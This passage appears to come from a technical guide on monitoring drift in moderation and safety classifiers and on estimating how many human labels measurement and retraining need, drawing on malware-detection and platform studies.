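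A neural network was right 82.5% of the time without retraining, 96.7% when retrained on every batch, and 94.9% when retrained only after an alarm, which took over 65% fewer rounds of retraining. An earlier paper, *Cluster Analysis and Concept Drift Detection in Malware* (Mishra and Stamp, 2025), used a different alarm and found that alarm-driven retraining generally came within 1% of periodic retraining.

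This is good evidence that alarms can save computing power, but much weaker evidence that they can save labels. Someone had already sorted the programs by family before the alarm examined them, and a working classifier has to make that judgement itself. Each retraining also used labels for 30 of the 50 programs in the batch. The researchers chose the classifiers' settings using the test programs, so the accuracy figures are higher than a company should expect.

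For a safety classifier, labels usually cost far more than retraining. It makes sense to label early when an alarm goes off, but not to postpone scheduled labeling because none has. Otherwise, if the alarm can't detect a change, the classifier will go without an update indefinitely.

### Appeals, reports and planted items

Users' appeals provide some information about errors. Suppose one in ten people appeals when the imaginary platform wrongly removes a post. The usual 889 wrong removals a day lead to about 89 successful appeals. If wrong removals double, so do successful appeals, and the team can see that something is wrong. YouTube's falling precision in 2020 showed up in its appeals in much the same way.

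Appeals provide almost no information about misses, because scammers don't complain when their posts stay up. Successful appeals can even fall as the classifier gets worse, and the appeals team would report that as an improvement. When recall falls to 60% and precision stays the same, wrong removals fall from 889 to 667 a day, and successful appeals fall from 89 to about 67.

User reports can reveal misses, but the number of reports also depends on how willing people are to report. If users report 5% of missed violations, 2,000 misses a day produce 100 valid reports. If misses then double but users report half as often because they never hear back, the platform still gets 100 valid reports a day. Some violations are also seen only by people who don't want to report them. A drug buyer won't report the seller, and someone who gets a chatbot to write malware won't report the chatbot.

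Reports and appeals are weaker signals when nobody reviews them. An unread report might describe a real violation or a personal grudge, and an undecided appeal shows only that the person who posted disagreed with the decision. If reviewers can't read everything, they can check a random sample of 100 reports a week and record how many were valid and how the classifier scored the reported posts.

Such signals can also arrive late. Fraud teams typically wait 30 to 180 days to learn from payment disputes whether a decision was right, according to Solozobov. In *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation*, an alarm with immediate access to correct labels went off soon after precision began to fall. When the labels were a week late, the alarm went off several simulation steps later. With delays of months or years, which are realistic for mental-health outcomes, it never went off. On the imaginary platform,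 a 30-day delay at 60% recall would mean 60,000 more missed violations than usual.

A team can also feed test items with known labels into the live system without showing them to users. If the classifier normally catches 160 of 200 test violations and today catches 90, something has probably broken, perhaps a threshold setting or the program that reads images.

A frozen classifier gives the same item the same score every time, so old planted items can reveal a fault in the system but not drift in what people post. To test for drift, the team needs new items in current slang, and someone who knows the slang has to collect or write them.

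Old items are more useful for an AI monitor, because an update to the monitored model can change the monitor's scores for the same prompts. Sahoo and colleagues recommend testing on labeled data at every model update. When the correct label depends only on the prompt, a company can reuse its existing reference set for these tests at little cost.

The table gives the signal that is easiest to collect and can reveal each kind of failure. In the last three rows, that signal is a new human judgement.

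| Failure | Cheapest signal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| A fault in the system, such as a wrong threshold | Old planted items | Anything new that people post |
| A model update that makes an AI monitor stale | The reference set, run through the updated model | New kinds of misuse |
| A large influx of unfamiliar material | A change in scores | Whether the material is harmful |
| More wrongful removals | Successful appeals, as a share of removals | Mistakes that nobody appeals |
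| Misses that upset other users | Reports that a person has checked | A change in users' willingness to report |
| New slang in a small part of the traffic | New planted items from someone who knows the slang | Slang that this person hasn't met |
| A new meaning for posts that look the same | Fresh human labels on posts of that kind | Other kinds of post |
| Misses that nobody reports, or fewer flags for no clear reason | Human labels on a random sample of unflagged items | Very rare violations, unless the sample is large |

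## Calculating how many labels measurement needs

Human labels on a random sample can reveal failures that alarms, appeals and user reports miss, but only if the sample is large enough. Rarer violations require more labels, so some measurements take a few hours of work and others take several years.

### Precision, prevalence and recall

Suppose a team labels n randomly chosen items and finds that a share p of them break the rule. Another random sample would give a slightly different share. The usual 95% margin of error, h, is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n). In about 95 of every 100 such samples, the result falls within h of the true share. Rearranging gives the number of labels for a chosen margin:

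n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) ÷ h²

On the imaginary platform from earlier sections, the classifier's precision is 90%. To measure it to within three percentage points, the team needs 3.84 × 0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 0.03², or about 384 labeled flags. Halving the margin of error takes four times as many labels. The same 384 labels would do almost as well on a platform with a thousand times more traffic.

Prevalence is only 0.1%, so a margin of three percentage points would be useless. A more sensible aim is an estimate within a fifth of the true value, between 0.08% and 0.12%. That requires 3.84 × 0.001 × 0.999 ÷ 0.0002², or about 96,000 labels on random items, of which about 96 will be violations. For rare harms, the relative margin is roughly 1.96 divided by the square root of the number of violations in the sample, so measuring any rare harm to within a fifth requires about 96 violations. Measuring a harm ten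 times rarer therefore requires ten times as many labels.

Even a sample with no violations sets an upper limit on prevalence of about 3 divided by the number of labels. If people label 7,500 random items and find no violations, the team can be 95% confident that prevalence is below 0.04%.

Recall takes the most labels to measure, because the team has to find violations that the classifier missed. The platform's 9,991,111 unflagged items include 2,000 misses, about 1 in 5,000, so finding 100 of them takes about 500,000 labels. The team could then estimate that the classifier misses between 1,600 and 2,400 violations a day, which puts recall between 77% and 83%. The prevalence sample gives a rougher estimate without extra labels. The classifier will have flagged about 77 of the 96 violations in that sample, so recall is 80%, give or take eight points.

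The table assumes that a labeler judges one item a minute and spends 1,500 hours a year labeling.

| Measurement | Labels | Hours | Years of one person's work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision, to within 3 points | 384 flagged items | 6 | under 0.01 |
| Prevalence, to within a fifth | 96,000 random items | 1,600 | 1.1 |
| Recall, from 100 misses | 500,000 unflagged items | 8,300 | 5.6 |

Almost any organisation can afford to keep measuring precision, but precision can stay at 90% while misses double. A company that publishes only its precision therefore leaves out how much its classifier misses, which is more expensive to measure.

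A team that only wants warning of a large decline in recall needs fewer labels. In 100,000 unflagged items, it would find about 20 misses when recall is 80% and about 40 when recall is 60%. Chance would rarely produce such a large increase between two samples.

### Languages and kinds of harm

Those figures treat all violations as one group. Suppose the platform has ten languages and six rules, with violations spread evenly across them. Measuring precision for each of the 60 combinations takes 23,040 labels, or 384 hours, which is still feasible.

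Measuring prevalence requires a separate sample of 96,000 posts for each language. A language with few speakers needs as many labels as one with many, because the number depends on how rare violations are. One labeler can check a post against all six rules at once, so the rules don't need separate samples. But violations of each rule make up only 0.017% of posts, so finding 96 of them takes six times as many labels. The total across all languages is 5.76 million labels, or 96,000 hours of work, which would take 64 people a year.

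Few organisations will pay for enough labels to measure every combination precisely. A realistic plan is to measure the most common and most dangerous combinations precisely and accept an upper limit on the rest.

### Sampling more heavily where scores are high

The team can use the classifier's scores to find misses with fewer labels. Suppose 100,000 of the unflagged items scored just below the threshold, and 1,500 of the 2,000 misses are among them. The team labels a larger share of these items than of the others. To keep this from distorting the total, it weights each label by the number of items the label represents.

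| Unflagged items | Number | Misses among them | Labels | Misses found | Items each label represents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just below the threshold | 100,000 | 1,500 | 25,000 | 375 | 4 |
| Lower scores | 9,891,111 | 500 | 145,000 | about 7.3 | 68.2 |

The estimate is 375 × 4 + 7.3 × 68.2, or about 2,000 misses. These 170,000 labels give the same margin of error as 500,000 random ones and save about 5,500 hours of labeling.

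About 85% of the remaining uncertainty comes from the seven or so low-scoring misses. Suppose the team finds so few violations among low-scoring items that it cuts the labels there from 145,000 to 1,000. Each label then represents 9,891 items. In 95% of samples, the team finds no low-scoring misses and reports a total of about 1,500. In the other 5%, it finds at least one and reports more than 11,000. The estimates are still correct on average over many samples, but no single estimate is useful.

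Suppose new slang adds 2,000 misses that the classifier confidently scores as harmless. With 1,000 labels on low-scoring items, the team will still find none of these misses in 78% of samples and will report that nothing has changed. Successful evasion produces this kind of miss, so only the labels on low-scoring items can reveal it, even though they look like the most wasteful part of the sample.

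Pinterest samples in a similar way every day, as Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) describe in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*. An item's chance of selection depends on its views multiplied by its risk score, and a small constant added to the score keeps every item eligible. The resulting samples contained 6 to 11 times as many violations as samples weighted by views alone.

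In their simulation, weighting by score narrowed the margin of error by about 46%, an improvement that would otherwise take 3.4 times as many labels. Weighting by the fourth power of the score made the margin 2.9 times as wide as ordinary score weighting did, even though a fifth of the sampled items were violations, because a few items with very large weights dominated each estimate.

An organisation that freezes its classifier and uses the scores to choose its samples should also expect to need more labels as the classifier ages if it wants equally precise estimates. When Dobi and colleagues made the simulated scores much less informative, the estimates stayed correct on average, but the margin of error widened by 63%. Restoring the original margin would take about 2.7 times as many labels.

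Reweighting works only if the team records each item's chance of selection. Human labels made for training therefore can't make up for missing measurement labels if active learning picked the items without recording those chances.

### Combining a few human labels with many model-made ones

Prediction-powered inference uses a small set of human labels to correct a large set of model-made ones. The name dates from 2023, but the idea is older. As Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, point out, the basic version is the same as the "difference estimator" from survey sampling. Write f for the model's label and y for the human label, with 1 for a violation and 0 for a harmless item. The estimate is:

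(1/N) Σ f + (1/n) Σ (y − f)

The first term is the average model label on N items that only the model has labeled. The second is the average difference between the human label and the model's label on n items that have both.

Suppose the team wants to know the classifier's precision. People label 384 random flags and call 346 of them violations. A language model labels the same flags and calls 361 of them violations, which is too high by 15, or 3.9% of 384. The model also labels the day's other 8,505 flags and calls 93.0% of them violations. Subtracting the 3.9 points of error gives a corrected estimate of 89.1%. If the model and the people disagreed on 19 of the 384 flags, the margin of error is about 2.3 points, compared with 3.0 from the human labels alone. Without the model, the team would need about 670 human labels to get the same 2.3-point margin.

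The estimate is unbiased, meaning correct on average over many samples, however bad the model is. If the model overstates violations by four points, the first term is four points too high on average, and the second term averages minus four points, which cancels the error. A worse model does make the margin of error wider.

This holds only if the human-labeled items are a random sample of the same traffic. Labels from last year's reference set, or on difficult cases that a model has passed to people, won't work because the correction would then reflect the model's errors on a different set of posts.

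*Surrogate-Based Prevalence Measurement for Large-Scale A/B Testing*, another 2026 paper, describes a method that needs fewer labels but runs into this problem. It calibrates a classifier's scores against reference labels once, then estimates prevalence from view logs without new labels. This is reasonable for comparing two versions of a product in the same week, since a calibration error will probably affect both. It is risky for detecting decay because it assumes that a given score still means the same chance of a violation.

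Skipping the correction is worse. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) shows how a model whose labels were in "substantial agreement" with people's could have led a researcher to publish a difference that did not exist.

### Why the saving is often less than half

In *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) work out how many human labels such methods can save. Let ρ be the correlation between the human labels and the model's. With unlimited model-made labels, n human labels can be worth at most n ÷ (1 − ρ²) human labels used alone. The team can therefore save at most a fraction ρ² of its human labels, or 40% if ρ² is 0.4. Dorner and colleagues prove that for yes-or-no labels, no unbiased method can beat this limit when people label a random sample.

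They then consider one model judging another's answers. If the judge agrees with the correct verdict at least half the time, but no more often than the other model answers correctly, ρ² can't exceed one half. No number of model-made labels could then cut the number of human labels needed by more than half.

Their experiments used a general-knowledge exam and a set of chatbot comparisons. With yes-or-no verdicts, the best possible gain stayed below a factor of two except when a leading model judged a much weaker one. The earlier studies they review rarely found gains above 50%. The models in these experiments are now old, but the proof doesn't depend on which models a team uses.

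The limit is especially restrictive when measuring prevalence. If each harmless item counts as a correct answer, the imaginary platform scores 99.9%, so the limit applies to any labeling model that is wrong on 1 item in 1,000 or more. A model that catches 90% of violations and wrongly marks 0.1% of harmless items would reduce the number of human labels needed from 96,000 to about 55,000. If it wrongly marked only 0.01% of harmless items, about 18,000 would be enough.

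High agreement with human labelers doesn't guarantee that a program will reduce the number of labels needed. If people mark 1 item in 1,000, a program that marked 1 in 1,000 at random would agree with them 99.8% of the time and report the right prevalence on average. But its marks would have zero correlation with theirs, so it wouldn't save any labels.

An organisation can sometimes raise the limit by using a better judge. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model it evaluates, the limit rises from two to four. A large language model checking a small trained classifier may well be that much better. In the precision example, the language model disagreed with people on 5% of flags, while the classifier was wrong on 10%. The actual gain was still below two because the limit is a best case. A company that evaluates its newest model with an older one is more likely to be held to the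 limit of two.

The other way around the limit is to stop choosing the human-labeled items purely at random. With the labeling model that wrongly marks 0.1% of harmless items as violations, about 1,000 human labels on items it called violations and 10,500 on items it called harmless would in theory match the 96,000 random labels. But the 10,500 would contain only about one violation, and a third of such samples would contain none. The team would therefore learn very little about what the model misses, a weakness this method shares with sampling by score.

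Two papers develop this approach. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, assigns more human ratings to the types of item where the model's ratings predict people's poorly. Brawand, Peterson and colleagues (2026), in *Active Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference*, choose which models to run on each item, then send items to people in proportion to the remaining uncertainty. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) instead keeps the random sample and tries to extract more information from the model's labels by adding a step that identifies where a model's preferences match people's. This method did clearly better than the standard one on data where the model's and people's preferences were only weakly correlated overall.

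Very small human samples bring a different problem. The standard method, PPI++, multiplies the model's labels by a weight, λ:

(λ/N) Σ f + (1/n) Σ (y − λf)

A weight of zero ignores the model, and a weight of one gives the basic estimate. With large samples, the best weight never does worse than human labels alone. But the team has to estimate that weight from its few human labels, and a bad estimate adds error. Mani and colleagues calculate that for bell-shaped data, the method helps only if the correlation exceeds 1 ÷ √(n − 2), which is 0.2 with 27 human labels and 0.1 with 102. They also show that using the same labels to choose the weight and make the estimate can make the margins of error too narrow. The team can avoid this by splitting the labels in half and using each half to set the weight for the other.

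For yes-or-no labels, the threshold depends on prevalence and the model's errors, so no single number of labels is always enough. Arawjo's rule of thumb is that ρ² should be at least 0.4 for the method to be worthwhile, and a model below 0.2 is too poor to use. A pilot with a few hundred human labels can usually show where a model falls relative to these limits if violations are common, as they are among flagged items. At a prevalence of 0.1%, 300 random labels would probably include no violations, which would make ρ² impossible to estimate.

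### How platforms measure prevalence

Meta estimates the share of views, not of posts, that go to violating content, because a post that nobody sees does little harm. It publishes a 95% range and gives 0.18% to 0.20% as an illustration. With simple random sampling, a range that narrow would take about 730,000 labeled views. Meta needs fewer labels for some rules because it samples more heavily where violations are more likely, so it would sample more heavily from Groups than from Feed if violations were more common in Groups. The measure covers the parts of Facebook and Instagram that account for more than 90% of views, but leaves out private messages.

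Meta's *Precision* (2025) describes measuring precision by labeling a sample of the content the company acted on. This is much better evidence than successful appeals because it also counts mistakes that nobody contested.

In both descriptions, people apply the labels. Meta has since started using AI for some of the prevalence work, but its overview for the first half of 2026 doesn't include the share of labels that came from models.

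Pinterest is more open about its method. Language models label its daily samples, and people check a random subset. Dobi and colleagues report that this is about 15 times faster than human review and costs less than a tenth as much. A typical sample has between 10,000 and 100,000 items a day, depending on the policy. In one policy area, 10,000 labels a day are enough to detect a 5% change from one week to the next. By the formulas above, detecting that change requires roughly 900 violations in each day's sample, so the same number of labels would probably be less sensitive to changes in a much rarer harm.

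A tenfold saving is consistent with the limit that Dorner and colleagues proved, because their limit applies to estimates that match human judgement on average. Pinterest instead accepts the model's figure as long as it stays within a set distance of the human one. This works well for following trends, provided the model's errors stay constant, but less well for stating how common a rare harm is.

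The main danger is false positives. At a prevalence of 0.1%, a model that catches 90% of violations and wrongly marks 0.1% of harmless items will report a prevalence of 0.19%, nearly double the truth. A formula from medical screening can correct this. With r for the model's recall and f for the share of harmless items that it wrongly marks:

true prevalence = (measured prevalence − f) ÷ (r − f)

Here that gives (0.0019 − 0.001) ÷ (0.9 − 0.001), or 0.1%. Pinterest normally publishes the uncorrected figure and applies the correction when f reaches about a tenth of the measured prevalence, or when the gap between model and human labels approaches the smallest change it wants to detect.

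Estimating such a small f from random checks takes many human labels on harmless items. Having people check every item the model called a violation takes fewer labels, only about 180 in a sample of 96,000. This removes most of the false positives but does not count the violations the model missed.

Changing the model can also shift measured prevalence, just as new labeling procedures did at Meta. In one policy area, the models that Dobi and colleagues tested had recall ranging from 14 points below a single human reviewer's to 4 points above. A team should therefore run the old and new models on the same sample before switching.

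### When the labelers disagree

A larger sample can't settle what counts as a violation. Suppose a sample of 96,000 items contains 80 clear violations and 30 borderline posts. A lenient team clears all 30 and reports a prevalence of 0.083%. A strict team counts all 30 as violations and reports 0.115%. With ten times as many labels, the margin of error from sampling would shrink to about 6% of the estimate, but the gap between the two teams' estimates would stay the same.

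Published margins of error usually leave out labelers' mistakes. Meta's ranges express uncertainty from sampling, and the company notes separately that labelers' mistakes could affect the result. Dobi and colleagues say that in many policy areas, inconsistent decisions and changes in topic cause more of the daily variation than sampling does. Labeler training can also shift the figures. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2024* (2024) attributes a rise in the measured prevalence of violent content on Facebook to better training, more than a year before the similar episode in 2025.

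Part of the disagreement is ordinary error, which second opinions can reduce. In Pinterest's tests, a majority vote of three reviewers scored 3.4 points higher on F1 than a single reviewer in one policy area and 2.7 points higher in another. Having three people label all 96,000 items would triple the cost. But it costs very little to have a second person check only the items that the first labeler called violations, and this catches the false positives, which distort the figure most when violations are rare.

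Misses by labelers are harder to fix, and random sampling makes them more likely. People who search for something rare tend to overlook it when it appears, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. Epping and Caplin (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, studied it on a medical labeling platform where 20% of the unlabeled images were positive. Labelers also got feedback on test images, of which either 20% or 50% were positive. The paper recommends adjusting that share, asking labelers for probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers, and recalibrating the answers statistically. If 0.1% of posts are violations, someone who reads random posts sees one in about 17 hours of work, so the effect could be much stronger than in the study. Mixing in known violations should help, as long as the team leaves them out of the count.

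Some disagreement will remain even among careful experts. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) points out that people can have good reasons to read the same item differently, so variation among their labels is not always noise to remove. A team can publish its prevalence figure together with the share of items on which its labelers disagreed. If they disagreed on 0.03% of all items, a rise in prevalence from 0.10% to 0.11% may mean only that they labeled a few more borderline items positive.

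## Calculating how many labels retraining needs

Measuring recall takes hundreds of thousands of labels because the team has to find rare misses in a random sample. Retraining takes far fewer because the team can choose which items to label. The best evidence on how many labels retraining needs comes from malware detection, where researchers can go through years of programs in date order and measure how much each extra batch of labels would have helped.

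### How active learning chooses items

Active learning runs in weekly or monthly rounds. The current classifier scores all the new items, and a selection rule ranks them by how much labeling them would probably help. People label as many from the top of the list as the budget allows. The team then adds these labels to the old ones, retrains the classifier, tests it and uses it until the next round.

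The basic selection rule is uncertainty sampling, which picks the items the classifier is least sure about. If s is the classifier's estimate of the chance that an item breaks the rule, the item's uncertainty is:

1 − max(s, 1 − s)

Four posts that score 0.03, 0.45, 0.70 and 0.98 have uncertainties of 0.03, 0.45, 0.30 and 0.02. With a budget of two labels, people would label the second and third. Labels on the other two would probably confirm what the classifier already predicts, so retraining on them would change little.

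### What the first few labels buy

In *TESSERACT*, Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024) measured how performance rises with the number of labels. They collected 259,230 Android apps from 2014 to 2018, about 10% of them malware. They trained classifiers on the 2014 apps and tested them on apps from each of the next 48 months. One classifier was Drebin, a simple linear design from 2014 that uses features such as the permissions an app requests. Both the apps and the classifier are now old, but few experiments cover such a long period.

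To summarise performance over the whole period, they define a time-averaged score called area under time (AUT). With Pₖ for the F1 score in month k, and N months:

AUT = (1 ÷ (N − 1)) × Σ (Pₖ + Pₖ₊₁) ÷ 2, for k from 1 to N − 1

The formula averages each month's score with the next month's, then averages the results. Monthly scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6 give 0.75 and 0.6, so the AUT is 0.675. A single figure can hide a steep decline like Drebin's, which without updates averaged 0.72 in the first year and 0.39 in the fourth.

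The table shows Drebin's results when the team used uncertainty sampling to pick a fixed share of each month's apps to label. The last column is the improvement over no updates divided by the improvement from labeling everything.

| Share of new apps labeled | Labels over 48 months | Labels a month | Time-averaged F1 | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 0% |
| 1% | 1,993 | 42 | 0.632 | 46% |
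| 5% | 10,052 | 209 | 0.698 | 68% |
| 10% | 20,127 | 419 | 0.705 | 70% |
| 25% | 50,355 | 1,049 | 0.763 | 90% |
| All | 201,490 | 4,198 | 0.794 | 100% |

On average, each of the first 1,993 labels improved F1 more than 300 times as much as each of the last 151,135. Kan and colleagues cite an estimate that an average company can label 80 programs a day by hand. At that rate, labeling 1% of a month's programs would take half a day, and labeling all of them would take 52 days.

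A neural network using the same features also got about half of the possible gain from 1% of the labels over four years, but only 14% in the first two years. An organisation that tries a small budget for a year could wrongly conclude that the labels are useless.

The researchers also tried setting doubtful apps aside for people to check, without retraining Drebin on the answers. This required 29,391 checks and raised F1 only to 0.537, while retraining on 20,127 labels raised it to 0.705. An organisation that already pays people to decide uncertain cases should therefore also use their decisions as training labels.

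Windows and PDF malware drifted less than Android malware. Without updates, a Windows classifier had a time-averaged F1 of 0.80 over 21 months, and a PDF classifier had one of 0.97 over ten weeks. Ten weeks is too short to show much drift, but the Windows result suggests that some organisations need fewer labels than the Android figures imply.

### When 50 labels do the work of 400

A better selection rule can reduce the number of labels further. In 2023, Chen and colleagues trained a classifier on one year of Android apps, and its F1 fell from 0.99 to 0.76 within six months. They then developed a classifier that places apps from the same malware family very close together, apps from different malware families fairly close, and harmless apps far from all malware. The selection rule favours apps whose nearest labeled neighbours have labels that differ from the classifier's prediction.

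On apps from 2013 to 2018, a classifier without updates missed 38% of malware on average. With 200 new labels a month, the best earlier method missed 14% and the new method missed 9%. The new method reached an F1 of 0.89 with 50 labels a month, while earlier methods needed 400.

That eightfold saving looks smaller on other measures. The best earlier method, a linear classifier with uncertainty sampling, already had an F1 of 0.877 with 50 labels, and another 350 labels raised it by little more than 0.01. The table compares the share of malware that each method missed, including on a second set of apps from 2020 and 2021.

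| Labels a month | 2013–18, earlier method | 2013–18, new method | 2020–21, earlier method | 2020–21, new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 16.9% | 15.2% | 48.8% | 27.7% |
| 100 | 15.4% | 13.7% | 43.1% | 27.4% |
| 200 | 14.1% | 9.4% | 40.3% | 27.7% |
| 400 | 12.9% | 7.8% | 34.7% | 21.5% |

On the older apps, the new method missed about as much malware with 50 labels as the earlier one did with 100, so it halved the number of labels needed for that miss rate. Both methods did much worse on the newer apps, where giving the new method 200 labels instead of 50 made no difference. The number of labels that was enough in one period may be far too small in another.

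The new method also depends on a well-labeled starting collection. When *SEED* tested it with only part of the starting data labeled, the method's time-averaged area under the precision-recall curve fell from 0.879 to 0.780 on Android apps and from 0.795 to 0.613 on Windows programs. An organisation with a small monthly budget should therefore keep its old labels.

### Uncertainty sampling can lose to chance

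*Label-efficient Training Updates for Malware Detection over Time* (Minnei, Manca and colleagues, 2026) compared eight selection rules on the same data. The table shows average F1 for three of them, with the threshold set to flag 1% of harmless programs. The "varied" rule, called BADGE, picks items that the classifier is uncertain about and that differ from one another.

| Share labeled | Windows, random | Windows, uncertain | Windows, varied | Android, random | Android, uncertain | Android, varied |
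|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.663 | 0.663 | 0.663 | 0.800 | 0.800 | 0.800 |
| 1% | 0.767 | 0.683 | 0.783 | 0.785 | 0.809 | 0.829 |
| 2% | 0.814 | 0.714 | 0.819 | 0.799 | 0.829 | 0.840 |
| 5% | 0.831 | 0.853 | 0.865 | 0.812 | 0.844 | 0.850 |
| 10% | 0.865 | 0.904 | 0.903 | 0.816 | 0.855 | 0.863 |
| All | 0.914 | 0.914 | 0.914 | 0.854 | 0.854 | 0.854 |

On Windows programs, random selection clearly beat uncertainty sampling at the two smallest budgets. A small batch of the most uncertain items can be unrepresentative if, for example, it contains many versions of one odd program. On Android, random selection at 1% was slightly worse than no retraining. The varied rule did well on both, so it is the safest of the three for a small budget. *CITADEL* (2025) also uses several criteria to choose items.

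Minnei and colleagues conclude that a team can do without up to 90% of its labels, but the remaining 10% can still be a lot of work. Their Windows collection has 1.5 million programs over two years, so 10% is about 6,000 a month. They also found that adding the classifier's own labels helped only when people labeled less than about 2% of the programs.

Minnei and colleagues' frozen Windows classifier also scored far below the one in *TESSERACT*, although both teams used programs from 2017 and 2018. Minnei's team trained on one month of data instead of three and used a different type of classifier. How fast a classifier goes out of date therefore depends on how a team builds it as well as on the malware.

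### The theory of learning a moving target

Even with a perfect selection rule, a team can't label once and stop, because old labels become less relevant as the items or the rules change. Training only on the newest labels leaves the team with too few, but going further back adds more labels that no longer apply.

Learning theory describes this trade-off. Suppose a team buys m labels a month and trains on the last k months of them. A simplified formula for the classifier's error is:

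error ≈ c ÷ (mk) + rk

The first part is the error from having too few labels, where c is larger for rules that are harder to learn. The second is the error from old labels, where r is the drift rate, meaning the error that each extra month of old labels adds. The total is lowest when k = √(c ÷ (mr)), which gives:

lowest achievable error ≈ 2√(cr ÷ m)

With c = 40 and a drift rate of one percentage point a month, the formulas give these results:

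| Labels a month | Best number of months to train on | Lowest achievable error |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 4 | 8% |
| 1,000 | 2 | 4% |
| 4,000 | 1 | 2% |

Halving the error takes four times as many labels. If drift becomes four times as fast, the team needs four times as many labels a month to keep the error the same. A team that buys more labels should also drop old ones sooner.

The formula assumes randomly chosen items, correct labels, steady drift and a classifier capable of learning the rule perfectly. If labels are noisy or the classifier can't fit the rule exactly, the first part of the error shrinks only with the square root of the number of labels. Halving the avoidable error then takes eight times as many labels.

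Real results can be even worse. Raising Drebin's label budget from 25% to 100% quadrupled the number of labels, but narrowed the gap between its time-averaged F1 and a perfect score only from 0.237 to 0.206. The formula uses an error rate rather than F1, but the small improvement suggests that Drebin's simple design had become the main limit. An organisation in that position should improve the classifier before buying more labels.

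### Confident mistakes

Uncertainty sampling selects samples on which the classifier has low confidence, so it passes over mistakes made with high confidence. In June 2014, a ransomware family called Mecor appeared in the apps that Chen and colleagues studied. Both the best earlier method and their new one missed every Mecor sample, and Mecor made up 47% of all missed malware that month. Uncertainty sampling picked no Mecor samples for labeling, and F1 stayed low for the rest of the year. The new method picked some in June, and its F1 recovered from 0.83 to 0.94 in July.

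Confident mistakes are common in moderation too. In *Efficient, Uncertainty-based Moderation of Neural Networks Text Classifiers*, Andersen and Maalej (2022) trained three types of neural network to detect toxic Wikipedia comments. Average confidence was at least 95% when the networks were right and 77% to 89% when they were wrong, depending on the network and how the researchers measured confidence. Sending the least certain comments to people therefore corrected more mistakes than sending random ones. But average confidence in wrong decisions was still far above the 50% that uncertainty sampling prioritizes.

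Part of the budget should therefore go to items chosen at random, regardless of their score. But on the imaginary platform from earlier sections, only about 1 in 5,000 unflagged posts is a missed violation, so a random sample of 500 from all posts would have about a 10% chance of including one.

The team can improve those odds by sampling from traffic where misses are more likely, such as posts from new accounts that mention prices. If 1% of those posts are violations that the classifier rates as harmless with high confidence, labeling 500 at random will turn up about five, and the chance of finding none is below 1%. If the team uses the classifier's scores to choose posts within that group, it will miss the same violations again. Once labelers have found five posts with a new code word, they can search for others that use it.

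Once the team has calculated that month's figures, it can also use violations found in the prevalence sample as training examples. It must then leave them out of any test of the retrained classifier.

### From malware to moderation

The malware experiments assume that the labeler is always right. Kan and colleagues took their labels from VirusTotal, a service that checks files with many antivirus programs. They counted an app as malware if at least four programs flagged it and as harmless if none did, and left out the roughly 9% of apps in between. Chen and colleagues also used antivirus verdicts in place of human analysts, assuming that the verdicts become correct over time.

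A moderation team can't leave out borderline cases, and uncertainty sampling sends labelers more of them. Suppose labelers misjudge 5% of ordinary posts and 25% of borderline ones. Labels for 1,000 random posts would include about 50 errors, while labels for 1,000 borderline posts would include about 250. *SEED* reduces the effect of unstable labels by waiting before it stores them for reuse, which gives antivirus verdicts time to stabilize, but disputed posts need a second opinion or a clearer rule.

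Violations are also much rarer on most platforms than in the malware datasets. Bates and Gurevych (2023), in *Like a Good Nearest Neighbor*, trained moderation classifiers on 100 to 1,000 labels with different shares of violations. On a set of insincere questions, a RoBERTa classifier trained on 1,000 labels with very few violations had an average precision (a summary of precision across levels of recall) of 0.42. When it was trained on 100 labels, half of them violations, its average precision was 0.47. Finding violations to label can therefore help more than labeling more harmless posts. The study did not test the classifiers on later posts, so it can't show how quickly those labels would go out of date.

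*Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels* (Krause and Chang, 2025) claims a large reduction in the labels needed to moderate ads in Google's advertising business. Krause and Chang first had a language model label ads as violations or harmless. They grouped similar ads within each label, found where violation groups overlapped with harmless ones, and sent experts pairs of similar ads that had received different labels. They trained the next version of the model on some of the experts' labels, tested it on the rest, and repeated the process five or six times.

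The table compares this method with training on about 100,000 labels from crowdworkers. It shows how well each model agreed with the experts, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

| | Easier task | Harder task |
|---|---|---|
| Expert labels used for training | about 400 | about 250 |
| Smaller model: crowd labels, then expert labels | 0.24, 0.25 | 0.13, 0.13 |
| Larger model: crowd labels, then expert labels | 0.36, 0.56 | 0.23, 0.38 |
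| Experts with one another | 0.81 | 0.78 |

For the smaller model, training on a few hundred expert labels worked as well as training on 250 to 400 times as many crowd labels. For the larger model, it worked clearly better. The factor of 10,000 in the title refers to larger models that Google already uses, for which Krause and Chang give no detailed results.

The results can't be attributed to active learning alone, because the labelers, the choice of ads and the share of violations all changed at once. About 5% of the crowd-labeled ads were violations, compared with 40% of the expert-labeled ones. The researchers also tested every model on ads from the selected set of confusing ads, which favours models trained on similar ads. The tests don't measure how well the models handle ordinary ads or ads from six months later.

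The findings about label quality are more useful for an organisation planning cuts. Crowdworkers' agreement with the experts was 0.59 on the easier task and 0.41 on the harder one. Krause and Chang report that labels need agreement above 0.8 to reliably beat crowd labels. If an organisation can keep only a few labelers, it should keep those who apply the rule most consistently, even if they cost more per label.

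A team may also be able to use new labels before retraining. *Google Ads Content Moderation with RAG* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that retrieves relevant examples and gives them to a language model along with the ad it has to judge. The paper reports that the system can start enforcing against a new kind of violation within days.

AI monitors need labels in bursts because much of their drift happens when a new model is released or a new kind of attack appears. A fixed monthly quota could leave a team with too few labels in the week after a release, so the team should keep part of the year's labeling budget in reserve.

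### A monthly budget

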